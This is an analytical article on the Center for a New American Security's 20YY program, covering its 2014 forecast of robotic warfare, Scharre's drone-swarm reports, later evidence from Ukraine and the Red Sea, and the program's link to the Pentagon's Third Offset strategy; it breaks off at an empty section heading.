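# The 20YY program of the Center for a New American Security: robotics, autonomy and the future of warfare

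## The program and its 2014 forecast of robotic war

The 20YY Warfare Initiative was a research program on robotics, autonomy and other new military technologies at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. It began on 22 January 2014 with *20YY*, in which Work and Brimley (2014) forecast a way of war where uncrewed and autonomous systems would be central to combat for the United States, its allies and its adversaries. An uncrewed system, called "unmanned" in the 2014 documents, is a vehicle or craft with no person aboard, whether it is piloted remotely or steers itself. Work and Brimley called this way of war the "20YY regime" and deliberately left its date open.

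### CNAS, the authors and the publications

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007. It describes itself as independent and bipartisan. It has close ties to government, and Newsday's *Shawn Brimley, who led military modernization push, dies* credits it with producing many of the top Pentagon and State Department officials of the Obama years. It also takes money from the industry it writes about. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile from a conservative watchdog, reports about $6.7 million from Pentagon contractors and $4 million from the US government between 2019 and 2023.

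Robert Work, the senior author, was the center's chief executive. He had served 27 years in the Marine Corps, then ran and analyzed war games for the Pentagon at another think tank, and was Under Secretary of the Navy before joining CNAS, according to CNAS's *Center for a New American Security Names New Chief Executive Officer* (2013). Shawn Brimley, the director of studies, had worked on strategy at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff; he died in January 2018, aged 40. Paul Scharre, who contributed to the report and directed the program, was a former Army Ranger who had worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013. There he led the working group that drafted DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, according to his biography for a congressional commission, USCC's *Paul Scharre* (2023).

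Work soon left to become Deputy Secretary of Defense. The Senate confirmed him on 30 April 2014 (CNAS, 2014), and Scharre continued the program. Scharre published two reports on *Robotics on the Battlefield* that year. The first, in May, covered the range, endurance and risk-taking of single robots, and the second, in October, covered swarms. Andrew Herr and Scott Cheney-Peters wrote a study of powered exosuits for maritime operations. *Directed-Energy Weapons* (Ellis, 2015), published in April 2015, assessed lasers and high-power microwaves.

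The "20YY" label then faded from use. Scharre's Senate testimony of November 2015, *Future of Warfare* (2015), still listed him as director of the "20YY Future of Warfare Initiative", but by March 2017 his title no longer included "20YY". That July, CNAS put him in charge of its Technology and National Security Program, and the subject moved there with him. *Paul Scharre Named Director of CNAS Technology and National Security Program* (Urwitz, 2017) included artificial intelligence and autonomy in the program's remit.

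### The basic concepts

A guided munition corrects its course after launch, so its accuracy doesn't depend on range. Unguided munitions miss by more as range increases, so an attacker must either fire many of them or get close. In the Second World War, half the bombs that American aircraft dropped landed more than 3,300 feet from the aim point. From February 1972 to February 1973, US tactical aircraft dropped 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia. Work and Brimley cite 5,107 direct hits and another 4,000 within 25 feet, together about 87 percent of the bombs dropped. An attacker with guided munitions can fire from scattered, distant positions and needs only enough munitions to saturate the defenses, so a small force may beat a much larger one that lacks guided munitions.

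Long range makes it harder to find the target. A battle network solves this problem by linking sensors that build a picture of the battlefield, command posts that share the picture and give orders, and the weapons themselves. Britain had such a network in 1940. Radar stations and human spotters reported to operations centers over radio and buried telephone cable, and the centers directed fighters and anti-aircraft guns. The network kept German bombers from arriving by surprise, but the fighters still had to get close and fire unguided rounds. Work and Brimley regard the combination of guided weapons and battle networks as the present way of war. When a defender uses this combination to keep an opponent out of a region, the weapons are called anti-access weapons. Their leading example is China's land-based ballistic missiles, which by 2014 could reach American bases throughout East Asia.

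They use "military regime" to mean the weapons, tactics, strategy and organization that define how armies fight over a recognizable period. A regime changes through a "military-technical revolution", a sharp rise in combat power that requires new operating concepts and new organizations as well as new technology. They avoid "revolution in military affairs", a phrase fashionable in the 1990s, because they associate it with two ideas they reject: that sensors would lift the fog of war, and that precision would make wars short and nearly bloodless.

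The report uses "autonomy" to mean a machine's ability to sense its surroundings and act on them without human control. Autonomy comes in degrees, and an aircraft that takes off, follows set waypoints and lands by itself has a little of it. People usually classify a weapon's autonomy by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only when a person decides to, as with the remotely piloted Reaper drone. With a human on the loop, the machine engages on its own while a person watches and can stop it; ships' close-in defenses against missiles can work this way. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the engagement. Israel's Harpy, a drone that finds and attacks enemy radars, already worked this way in 2014, and Work and Brimley note that the United States had nothing comparable. They expected fewer cases to require a human in the loop over time.

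### From guided weapons to cheap robots

Work and Brimley start from the loss of an American monopoly on guided munitions and battle networks. In the Gulf War of 1991 the United States showed what these could do against an army built for unguided fire, and for two decades no opponent could match it. Weaker opponents hid, dug in, fought among civilians or sought nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the technology spread. China built its own battle network around long-range missiles, Iran acquired guided weapons and passed some to Hezbollah, and a militant group could make a crude guided munition by packing explosives into a commercial drone. Work and Brimley concede that direct war between major powers was unlikely, and that small arms and even machetes would keep killing more people than guided weapons in most conflicts. But they argue that any American intervention would meet more accurate fire than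 before and lose more lives and equipment.

*20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age* also covers the rising cost of personnel and equipment. Compensation per active-duty service member rose 57 percent from fiscal year 2001 to fiscal year 2012, according to figures it takes from the budget analyst Todd Harrison. The paper gives the annual increase as 4.2 percent after inflation, which compounds to 57 percent, so the larger figure must also be adjusted for inflation. Crewed platforms were becoming more expensive too, because an aircraft, ship or vehicle needs costly stealth, long reach or strong defenses to survive against guided weapons. The F-22 and F-35 fighters cost far more than the aircraft they replaced. Unless defense spending rose a great deal, the United States could not replace its equipment one for one, and its forces would shrink just as the battlefield became more lethal.

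Uncrewed systems were to fill the gap. According to the report, government research had produced stealth, satellites and the Global Positioning System, but by 2014 companies selling to consumers and businesses were driving progress in computing, artificial intelligence, miniaturization and robotics. At least 75 countries were investing in uncrewed systems. The Pentagon counted 10,964 uncrewed aircraft, and Work and Brimley guessed that the total was about 20,000 systems with ground robots, undersea prototypes and the smallest drones included. They warned against reading much into these numbers because most of the machines supported crewed units, and many could fly only where nobody was shooting at them or jamming their signals.

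The last step is a return to large numbers, or "mass". Guided weapons had let a few good platforms do the work of many. Once both sides have these weapons, a small number of expensive platforms become valuable targets, and the side that can lose more platforms has an advantage. Since people and crewed platforms are too expensive to multiply, the extra mass has to come from swarms of cooperating robots that are cheap enough to lose. Scharre and Brimley (2014), in an article for the website War on the Rocks also titled *20YY*, describe this as a reversal of the trend toward fewer and more expensive platforms.

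The steps in this argument are not equally strong. Rising pay is mainly a problem for rich countries with volunteer armies, so it explains why the United States might want robots but not why the rest of the world would. To explain wider adoption, the forecast relies on the spread of commercial technology, which could hold even if the budget argument failed. The claim that robots are cheap is also weaker than it seems. The report admits that uncrewed systems built for heavily defended airspace may cost about as much as crewed ones, with the savings coming later, in training and operations. In a sympathetic blog review, *Thoughts on CNAS "Preparing for War in the Robotic Age"*, Safranski argued that states would have to choose between many simple robots and a few sophisticated ones, and that a rich state might try to price its rivals out by building the sophisticated kind. He doubted that the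 Pentagon's purchasing system could buy cheap robots quickly, especially where they threatened profitable older programs, and he warned that a force built around robots could collapse if an enemy found an effective countermeasure at the wrong moment.

Work and Brimley want cheap robots to overwhelm an enemy's defenses at a favorable cost-exchange ratio, meaning that the defender spends more to stop an attack than the attacker spends to make it. In their example from missile defense, stopping one ballistic missile takes two interceptors at $10 million to $15 million each, or $20 million to $30 million in total. But they also hope that electric weapons, chiefly lasers and electromagnetic rail guns, will help the defender by making each shot cheap. The case for attacking with masses of cheap robots weakens as those weapons improve, a tension that neither the report nor the review examines. Work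 and Brimley say only that the balance between offense and defense will shift in ways that are hard to foresee, which is fair, but much of their forecast depends on how it shifts.

### A forecast without a date

The name "20YY" adapts that of Future Warfare 20XX, a series of war games that ran from 1995 to December 2000. The sponsor was the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's office for long-range comparison of military power. In November 1993 Michael Vickers had drafted a paper for the office on what war might look like once two large states both had guided munitions and battle networks. The games pitted the United States and its allies against a large competitor of roughly equal technical standing. The organizers left the year unspecified so that nobody would waste time disputing when the imagined weapons would arrive, but the players assumed a date between 2025 and 2030.

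Players and observers concluded that nuclear weapons would continue to keep conventional war limited, that offense would have the advantage over defense, and that stealth in the broad sense would be central to survival. Work and Brimley treat China's missile forces as largely confirming the games. They also leave the date unspecified, as the games did, to avoid "needless debate over what decade or year it might occur".

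Leaving the year open is sensible for a war game, because the players need a setting and it doesn't matter whether it is 2026 or 2029. But an open date makes a forecast very hard to disprove. Work and Brimley write that the new regime is "no longer a matter of if, but only a matter of when". If robots are not central to combat in 2030, they may be in 2050. A critic would have to show that some obstacle is permanent, which is close to impossible for a technology that is still improving.

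The report also does not explain how to recognize when the regime has arrived. "Central to combat" could refer to the share of strikes that uncrewed systems carry out, their share of the budget, or the way commanders plan. The report's one precedent implies a low threshold. Work and Brimley call the 1991 Gulf War the defining battle of the guided-munitions revolution, although guided weapons made up less than 10 percent of the American munitions used in it. By that standard, a war could begin the 20YY regime even if most of the fighting still looked familiar.

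The report also grows more confident without offering much new evidence. Early on, it says that the next several decades "may" bring discontinuous change and that the four trends "may" spark a revolution. Some twenty pages later the authors are "convinced", although the pages in between mostly survey promising technologies.

An undated forecast gives little help to someone deciding what to buy, although the Pentagon takes decades to design and field major systems and would have to start early whether the change came in 2030 or 2045. Scharre himself argued that timing matters a year later, in his preface to Ellis's report. He wrote that the Pentagon had a long record of failed "next-gen" programs, could not bet on every technology, and had to judge how mature each one was. He has continued to place the decisive change in the future. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature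 of War* (December 2025) summarized his view that militaries are approaching a "battlefield singularity", a tipping point at which AI replaces people in much of the military and war outpaces human understanding. That threshold is more demanding than the 20YY regime, and it also has no date.

### The claims that can be checked

Several of the supporting claims are more specific, and these have had time to succeed or fail.

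The most precise forecast concerns the budget. Personnel costs took 34 percent of the Pentagon's base budget in fiscal 2012, and Work and Brimley warned that they could take 46 percent by fiscal 2021. They expected this squeeze to push the United States toward robots. The projection assumed that cost per service member would grow 2.6 percent a year after inflation while the total budget stayed flat or fell. With a constant number of troops and a flat budget, that growth rate brings the share to about 43 percent; reaching 46 also takes a budget cut of around 7 percent. Congress did not keep budgets flat. The Defense Department received roughly $700 billion for fiscal 2021, of which the military personnel account took about $160 billion. Even with the military health program added, the share was under a third, so the squeeze was much milder than Work and Brimley had feared. The active-duty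 force did shrink, from about 1.4 million in 2012 to about 1.3 million in the mid-2020s, but this was partly because of recruiting trouble.

The claim about commercial technology has proved far more accurate. In Ukraine, both armies have scouted with Chinese-made consumer quadcopters and built attack drones from hobby racing parts. Private companies have also built the leading AI systems. Scharre and Brimley warned in 2014 that the robotics revolution would happen whether or not the United States moved first, and judging by the war in Ukraine, they were right. Lasers and microwave weapons able to stop advanced threats are an exception, as Ellis noted in work for the program. They have no commercial market, so they advance only as fast as governments fund them.

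The report was too optimistic about communications. Remotely piloted systems depend on a data link, which an enemy can jam. Work and Brimley expected protected satellites, laser links and small, cheap terminals to ease most of this concern, and thought short-range links would keep a swarm connected in "even the most contested electromagnetic environments". By September 2014 the Pentagon's acting research chief, Al Shaffer, was saying that "we have lost the electromagnetic spectrum", a remark that Ellis connects to the spread of powerful, cheap, commercially available equipment for electronic warfare. The commercial market had lowered the price of jammers as well as drones. In Ukraine jamming became so heavy that both sides began steering some attack drones through a thin fiber-optic cable that unspools behind them in flight, and fitting others with software that completes the attack after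 the link fails. The forecast was partly right, since Ukrainian forces have controlled sea drones at long range through Starlink, a commercial satellite network with small terminals. But the link has remained a weak point for small drones near the front, which is one of the stronger reasons for giving them more autonomy.

Electric weapons have the poorest record of the four. The report says that military planners were "aggressively pursuing" them, but Ellis's figures suggest otherwise. The Pentagon put about $405 million into directed energy in fiscal 2014, only 36 percent of what it had spent in 2007, adjusted for inflation. Ellis acknowledged that the Pentagon had wanted such weapons since the 1960s and had spent billions on the Airborne Laser and the Space-Based Laser, neither of which reached maturity. He nonetheless judged that smaller lasers and microwave weapons might enter naval,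 air and ground forces "within the next decade" (by about 2025) if the Pentagon became serious about them, though he cautioned that they were "not yet game-changers". Work, by then at the Pentagon, was more enthusiastic. CNAS's *Focusing Like a Laser Beam on Directed Energy* (2015) quotes him calling high-energy lasers "potentially game changing".

Ellis's caution has proved more accurate. The Navy proposed suspending its rail gun program in its budget for fiscal 2022. Lasers got further. By 2025 the Navy had installed a few on destroyers and the Army had sent prototypes to the Middle East. In December 2025 Israel's military received its first operational Iron Beam, a ground-based laser for use against rockets and drones. But American destroyers defending shipping in the Red Sea from late 2023 mostly used missiles costing a million dollars or more to shoot down Houthi drones worth tens of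 thousands. Work and Brimley had described the same losing exchange in 2014, though this time the attackers were using cheap drones.

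## How Scharre's reports said robot swarms would fight

Work and Brimley expected swarms of cheap robots to bring large numbers back to the battlefield. Scharre's two *Robotics on the Battlefield* reports explain how these swarms would fight, starting with what a single vehicle can do.

### What one vehicle gains without a crew

In Part I, Scharre credits uncrewed vehicles with range, persistence and daring. They can travel farther and stay out longer than a crew could endure. Commanders can also send them where they would not send people, and *The Coming Swarm*, a short article Scharre wrote for CNAS in 2014, includes suicidal missions among the possibilities. He thought these qualities would matter most within reach of anti-access weapons.

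Removing the crew also has drawbacks. In *Ground Robotics*, his 2017 slides, Scharre noted that without a human brain on board, the vehicle must depend on a data link or its own software. He added that the gains in endurance, stealth and maneuverability shrink as vehicles get larger, presumably because a crew takes up a smaller share of a larger vehicle.

The MQ-9 Reaper's record in the 2026 war with Iran partly supports these claims. Its crews work in shifts on the ground, so it can stay in the air for 24 hours or more, which supports Scharre on persistence. But it is slow and not stealthy, and Iranian air defenses shot down Reapers during the campaign, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran war highlights the value of unmanned aircraft*. The United States lost the aircraft but no crew. That supports Scharre on daring, but only up to a point, because a Reaper costs around $30 million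 and commanders cannot treat it as expendable. Part II proposes using smaller, cheaper vehicles in much larger numbers to solve this problem.

### Mass

In Part II, Scharre claimed that swarms have advantages in mass, coordination, intelligence and speed. He restated the argument in early 2015 in a series for War on the Rocks.

The case for mass begins with shrinking fleets. From 2001 to 2008, the base budgets of the US Navy and Air Force, which exclude war spending, grew by 22 and 27 percent after inflation. Over the same years, according to Scharre (2015) in *Unleash the Swarm*, the number of ships fell by 10 percent and aircraft by 20 percent. Better aircraft do not fully make up for smaller numbers. In a 2008 simulation of an air war over Taiwan, the research institute RAND assumed that every missile from an American F-22 hit and every Chinese missile missed. The United States still lost,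 because the F-22s ran out of missiles and the remaining Chinese fighters attacked the tankers and command aircraft.

Scharre described that simulation in *America's Secret Weapon for Battlefield Dominance*, published in The National Interest in November 2014. He also blamed rising costs on development times of twenty to thirty years, which encourage planners to demand technology that does not exist yet and then to change their demands. He did not think complexity was the root cause, because an expensive car has about 100 million lines of code and the F-35 about 24 million, yet car prices have stayed fairly flat. His explanation seems plausible, but it also supports Safranski's doubt that the Pentagon could buy cheap robots quickly, because removing the pilot does not shorten a development program.

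Scharre's remedy was to divide the work of one expensive platform among many cheap ones. In *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity*, Scharre (2015) called such vehicles "attritable", meaning cheap enough that losing some in combat is acceptable. The enemy has to fire more munitions at more targets, and each hit removes only a little of the force, so the group can continue without any particular vehicle. He suggested, for example, fitting the Army's surplus Humvees and M113 armored carriers with remote-control kits for tens of thousands of dollars each. Their thin armor would matter less with nobody inside. He argued for a mix of cheap and expensive platforms.

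Large numbers of drones can also saturate a defense. Suppose a ship has 40 interceptors and faces 50 drones at once. Firing two at each target, it can engage 20 of them. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, both miss a given drone 4 percent of the time, so the ship stops about 19 drones and 31 get through. Firing one interceptor per drone would stop about 32 and let 18 through. Either way, if the attacker sends ten more drones, all ten get through because the ship has no interceptors left. This example leaves out the guns and jammers a real ship would also have.

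At Red Sea prices of $1 million per interceptor and $40,000 per drone, the defender spends $40 million against the attacker's $2 million, a cost-exchange ratio of roughly 20 to 1 before counting any damage. Guided rockets at around $30,000 each would cut the defender's bill to $1.2 million, less than the attacker spends. But the same 31 drones would get through unless the defender bought and carried more than 40 rockets per ship or the rockets hit more often than the interceptors did.

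A model by the naval analyst Wayne Hughes follows the same logic. In his salvo equation, the number of ships lost equals the number of well-aimed missiles that arrive minus the number the defenders stop, all divided by the number of hits needed to disable one ship. An attack does no damage until more missiles arrive than the defenders can stop, and every missile beyond that number hits. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) applies this model to drones and contrasts it with Frederick Lanchester's older equations for continuous aimed fire, in which doubling a force quadruples its strength. Lanchester's equations favor concentrating forces, but Hughes found that a weaker fleet could beat a stronger one if it spread out and fired effectively first.

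### Coordination, intelligence and speed

In *Unleash the Swarm*, Scharre wrote that "a deluge is not a swarm", because a large number of robots becomes a swarm only when they coordinate and adapt their actions to one another. Ants do this without a leader. Each ant returning from food leaves a chemical trail. Ants on the shortest route get back sooner, so that route gathers the strongest scent and attracts more ants, and the colony settles on it without any ant comparing the routes. Robots can also send messages over long distances and divide work among different types of machine, and people choose their task.

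Coordination would let a swarm attack from several directions at once, or let a group of small boats shift position to protect a larger ship. If some robots were lost, the others could spread out to restore a communications network or keep watching an area. Scharre used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean that robots could combine their observations by voting, which could improve target identification and make the group harder to fool. If five drones each identify an object correctly 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 84 percent of the time. But voting adds little when drones make the same mistake, as identical drones running identical software often will.

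Scharre argued that swarms gain speed because their members act without waiting for permission. He gave the example of the 2011 London riots, where rioters used BlackBerry phones to share the positions of police barricades, then scattered and regrouped elsewhere. The police had worse information and had to consult a chain of command.

Scharre placed swarming last in a historical sequence of four forms of warfare, which he took from John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt's *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (RAND, 2000; Scharre dates it 2005). In a melee, warriors fight as individuals. Massed formations, such as the Greek phalanx, let them support one another. In maneuver, multiple formations can move independently and outflank the enemy. In swarming, many small, dispersed units fight as a coherent whole. Each form needs better communication and organization than the one before, and Arquilla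 and Ronfeldt expected each to defeat its predecessor.

The sequence helps show what swarming requires, but it is weak evidence that swarming comes next. Scharre traces swarming tactics back to Genghis Khan and concedes that examples of all four forms date from antiquity. His better argument is that swarming suits robots more than people, because it requires things that armies find hard to accept with soldiers: a constant flow of information, units that commanders are willing to lose, and a great deal of freedom for whoever is closest to the enemy.

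### Who controls a swarm

One person cannot steer hundreds of drones individually, so people have to control the swarm as a whole. In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) described four ways to organize a swarm, from most to least centralized.

| Model | Bandwidth | Speed | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized: one planner gives every robot its task | High | Finds a good plan quickly, but reacts slowly to local surprises | Highest | Lowest, since everything depends on the planner and its links |
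| Hierarchical: "squad" controllers direct small groups and answer to higher controllers | High, with some decisions made locally | Finds a good plan quickly and reacts faster locally | Fairly high | Better, though losing a controller disrupts its group |
| Consensus: robots vote or bid for tasks | Low | Needs time to reach agreement | Lower | High, with no central controller to lose |
| Emergent: each robot reacts to its neighbors or surroundings | No direct messages | Reacts at once, but may take long to find the best overall solution | Lowest | Highest, since jamming messages has no effect |

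The choice of control model depends heavily on jamming. A central planner works well while communication links hold. A swarm without one can keep going when the links fail, but its commander knows less about what it will do. Scharre thought the best swarm would switch between models as conditions changed. He also suggested dividing the human work among three people, with one monitoring the vehicles, another setting goals and a third approving any use of force.

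### The objection from cheap guns

Shmuel (2018) made the sharpest attack on the idea in *The Coming Swarm Might Be Dead on Arrival*. Shmuel, an analyst at the Dado Center, an Israeli military research institute, argued that no drone can be cheap, fast, maneuverable and long-ranged at once, so a truly large swarm must consist of slow, fragile, low-flying machines, much like early airplanes. Anti-aircraft guns were already effective against such targets in the Second World War, and the computing that coordinates a swarm also helps gunners track many small targets and hit them with unguided shells. He put the price of such a shell at about $3,000 and that of the cheapest military drones at $28,000. One shell might also destroy several drones, so the cost-exchange ratio would favor the defender.

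Scharre replied on Twitter two days later, in a thread quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (2018). He agreed that drones were vulnerable to guns, but said they did not need to survive, because an attacker could build them cheaply and overwhelm the defense with numbers. This doesn't really answer Shmuel, because if a shell costs a tenth as much as the drone it destroys, sending more drones only loses the attacker more money.

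Events have supported Scharre's case better than his reply did. In Ukraine, small attack drones have sold for hundreds of dollars, well below the price of the shell Shmuel cited. Guns also have a short range, so a defender needs them near every worthwhile target, while the attacker can concentrate on one. Still, Shmuel was right that militaries had neglected cheap defenses. In *Countering the Swarm*, a CNAS report on American drone defenses, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) concluded that no single weapon would be enough and recommended buying more guns and low-cost rockets immediately. They placed more hope in high-power microwaves against true swarms, which can disable many drones at once but had reached American forces only as prototypes.

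Scharre also doubted that the United States would be the first to use swarms. In *Counter-Swarm*, Scharre (2015) warned that other states and armed groups could easily copy the software and had less invested in expensive platforms. He had already described the American obstacles in *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (Scharre, 2014). The Air Force resisted letting one person control several aircraft, even after the Secretary of Defense directed nearly $50 million to the technology in 2010. The Army accepted that idea but would not let soldiers at home fly its drones overseas. Scharre attributed this resistance to identity, saying that Air Force leaders valued piloting and Army leaders valued deploying to war. His warning was correct for cheap drones, which Iran and the groups it armed were using in large numbers against American forces before the United States had adequate defenses.

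### Cheap mass in recent wars

Ukraine provides the strongest evidence that mass has returned. By late 2025 it could make four million drones a year, according to Davis. One Ukrainian company was making more than 30,000 a month, while all American factories together were producing 50,000 standard 155mm artillery shells a month. Many of the Ukrainian drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Davis calculates that an army can build more than 130 FPV drones for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile. Even if only one in ten succeeds, that is 13 hits. Destroying a tank often takes several hits, which reduces the drones' advantage somewhat, but it remains large.

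Robots have also begun to replace soldiers on the ground. By February 2026 they were holding a growing part of Ukraine's front line, according to Livingstone (2026) in *‘We don’t have infantry’*. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces had attacked near Lyptsi with only air and ground robots, which Bolen (2025), in *Achtung—Swarm!*, calls the first all-robotic offensive of its kind. In a larger attempt in 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions without any soldiers, but Russian drones stopped them, according to Axe (2026) in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. The attack was daring in Scharre's sense, since no infantry were lost when it failed. But it also shows a problem to which he gave little attention. Davis argues that an army needs mass to take ground, while cheap drones make any concentration of forces easy to find and destroy,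 and this evidently applies to ground robots as well as to people.

In the Red Sea and at American bases in Iraq and Syria, cheap drones did heavy damage, as Scharre expected, but largely by wearing down the defense over months rather than by overwhelming it in one attack. Several attacks on the bases in October 2023 involved only one or two drones, most of which American forces shot down. On 19 October the destroyer USS Carney fought Houthi drones and missiles for ten hours. Pettyjohn and Campbell found that the damage came from the cumulative effect of the attacks, which injured troops and used up interceptors. In June 2025 the United States diverted anti-drone rockets meant for Ukraine to its own forces in the Middle East.

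In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and colleagues argued that drones remain vulnerable to air defenses and electronic warfare and do not remove the need for close combat. Bolen's account of the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, often described as a victory for drones, partly supports them. Azerbaijan's drones did great damage to Armenian air defenses and artillery, but fog grounded them for two days, and it took a ground offensive to capture the city of Shusha. But the paper was written before Ukraine was making drones by the million, and its examples mostly involve smaller numbers of more expensive aircraft. Its argument is now stronger against the claim that drones win wars by themselves than against the claim that drones have become central to fighting wars.

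### How far swarming has got

Coordination has come much more slowly. On 29 October 2022 Ukraine attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with nine aerial drones and seven sea drones, and in June 2025 its "Spider Web" operation used more than 100 FPV drones against Russian air bases. Both were human plans carried out with many machines, though Bolen calls the Sevastopol attack a swarm. Spider Web still relied heavily on human direction, according to The Cipher Brief. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes the routine use of the word "swarm" for Russia's mass attacks with long-range Shahed drones.

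The clearest early case of drones coordinating in combat involves software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. Ukrainian units had used it more than 100 times by autumn 2025, with three to eight drones at a time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Cipher Brief. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on military robotics, told The Cipher Brief that the components of a swarm existed but nobody had yet combined them. He doubted that a group of drones could adapt if its target or the defenses changed during an attack.

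Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, went further and said they had seen no true swarm anywhere. They count a group as a swarm only if it shares one picture of the situation, divides up the work by itself and has no central controller or lead drone. They call a hundred drones under one operator "robotic maneuver en masse". Both run companies that work on distributed software, so they have a commercial interest in this definition. It is also stricter than Scharre's, since one of his four models has a central planner. Much of the disagreement over whether swarms exist is about the definition. In September 2026, for instance, Fink and Westlake wrote in *NATO Drones* that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems.

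Developments in 2026 fit Scharre's definition better than the stricter one. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) recounts how a Bloomberg reporter watched Auterion demonstrate five small drones on a Maryland farm in August. The drones flew in formation. An operator marked five points on an old tank through the lead drone's camera, and each drone then flew to its own point without further control. In November the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) described a system already delivering cargo at the front. The operator marks an area, software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding, and the drones fly there without GPS. The operator then controls each one manually for the last few minutes. The ministry credits the system with helping one battalion double its deliveries within a month.

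These systems save operators' time and keep working under some kinds of jamming. But a person still chooses the target or finishes the flight, and software plans for the group in advance. Neither account describes drones voting on what they see or reassigning tasks when some are lost. Scharre expected these abilities to bring the largest gains beyond those from numbers alone. In 2014 he compared uncrewed systems to the tank and the aircraft at the end of the First World War, which were useful but confined to niche roles. Bolen made nearly the same comparison in 2025, when he proposed a regiment of 1,012 drones that would maneuver as a single force.

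## What the program contributed to the Third Offset strategy

Robert Work became Deputy Secretary of Defense on 1 May 2014, just over three months after he and Brimley published their report forecasting robotic war. He used the post to start the Third Offset strategy, the Pentagon's effort to regain a military-technical lead over China and Russia, with autonomy and human-machine teaming at its center. CNAS called the report the strategy's "intellectual foundation" in a foreword honoring Brimley after his death, so the phrase is partly a tribute.

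### The first two offsets

An offset strategy uses technology and new ways of fighting to make up for an opponent's advantage instead of matching it. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND study by Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), traces the first offset strategy to the 1950s, when the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and its main allies. President Eisenhower thought that matching them would cripple the American economy, so he relied on nuclear weapons, including small ones for the battlefield. The threat to use them became less believable as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew, because even a small weapon might start a general nuclear war.

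The second offset began in the mid-1970s. Soviet forces planned to attack in successive waves, with the later waves advancing through any gap the first one opened. In 1973 the Pentagon started a research program to counter this plan, and settled on conventional weapons accurate enough to achieve the same effects as small nuclear ones. Over the next decade the United States combined guided weapons with stealth aircraft, better sensors and a new doctrine, AirLand Battle, for striking the later waves before they reached the front.

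Neither of the two earlier offsets ever faced the Soviet invasion it was built to stop, and the Gulf War of 1991 tested the second only against a much weaker army. The history is therefore less certain than Work suggested at CNAS in December 2015, when he said of the two offsets, "We know it works" (*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, 2015). Nobody in Eisenhower's government spoke of an offset. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a senior intelligence official who worked with Work, told Gentile and colleagues that the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped Work give people permission to think differently.

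### What the third was supposed to offset

By 2014 China and Russia had nearly caught up with the United States in guided weapons and battle networks. Robert Work said this created three problems for American forces: getting into a region under missile fire as dense and accurate as their own, fighting there against equally advanced weapons, and doing both under cyberattack and jamming.

Scharre suggested that "offset" might be the wrong word for a strategy based on swarms of cheap robots. Both earlier offsets helped a smaller force face a larger one, whereas swarms would give the United States the larger numbers. His reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the United States can outbuild its opponent, and China makes most of the world's consumer drones. When the Pentagon adopted this approach in 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks presented it as a way to overcome China's advantage in mass,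 which is an offset in the old sense.

Hasik (2018) raised a more serious objection in *Beyond the Third Offset*, where he doubted that autonomy and artificial intelligence would give the United States an enduring advantage. CNA, a research organization that works for the Navy, points out that the Pentagon had paid for most of the technology behind the first two offsets. In the 1970s American planners could also assume that the Soviet Union would not be able to follow them into advanced electronics. Work accepted that neither condition still held and that the United States "shouldn't count on a lasting advantage". He hoped the country could stay ahead by moving faster than those copying it, which is a reasonable aim but a much more modest one than the name "Third Offset" suggests.

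### From the report to the policy

In June 2014 Work and two aides drew up a plan that covered strategy, operating concepts, new technology, wargames, and decisions about which weapons to reveal and which to hide. On 15 November Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced the Defense Innovation Initiative in a memo and a speech, said he expected it to become a third offset strategy, and put Work in charge. Work discussed the strategy at CNAS on 28 January 2015 in a joint appearance with a NATO commander, titled *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015). He returned on 14 December (*DoD Extends Technological, Operational Edge Into the Future*, Pellerin, 2015) and listed five technological components, most of which have a counterpart in the 2014 report.

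| Component in December 2015 | Work's examples | Closest passage in the 2014 report |
|---|---|---|
| Learning systems | Spotting early signs of covert aggression in large data sets; answering cyberattacks and new radar signals at machine speed | Computers that make sense of "big data"; autonomy where reaction time is critical |
| Human-machine collaboration in decisions | Chess; the F-35 helmet, which combines sensor data into one picture for the pilot | "Free play" chess; finding the best mix of human and machine intelligence |
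| Assisted human operations | Wearable electronics, head-up displays, perhaps exoskeletons | A powered combat suit for special forces; drugs that sharpen attention |
| Human-machine combat teaming | Apache helicopters with Gray Eagle drones; one commander directing a swarm | Navy patrol squadrons that mix aircraft and drones; swarms under human "mission-level control" |
| Networked semi-autonomous weapons that resist cyberattack and jamming | A small guided bomb that works without GPS | Warnings about cyberattack; protected communications |

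The second and fourth components match the report most closely. On the third, Work was more cautious in office. He supported equipment that assists soldiers but set aside drugs or implants that would enhance them, and said that adversaries' work on enhancement "scares the crap out of us". The fifth component matches the report least. The report predicted that better communications would solve most of the jamming problem. By December 2015, Ukrainian commanders had told Work that Russian jamming was making their drones fall out of the sky, and he wanted weapons that could work without GPS.

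The list does not include the report's most distinctive idea, large numbers of robots cheap enough to lose. Work mentioned swarms of small boats as an example of combat teaming, but he did not make low cost or large numbers a component of the strategy.

### Human-machine teaming and the lesson of chess

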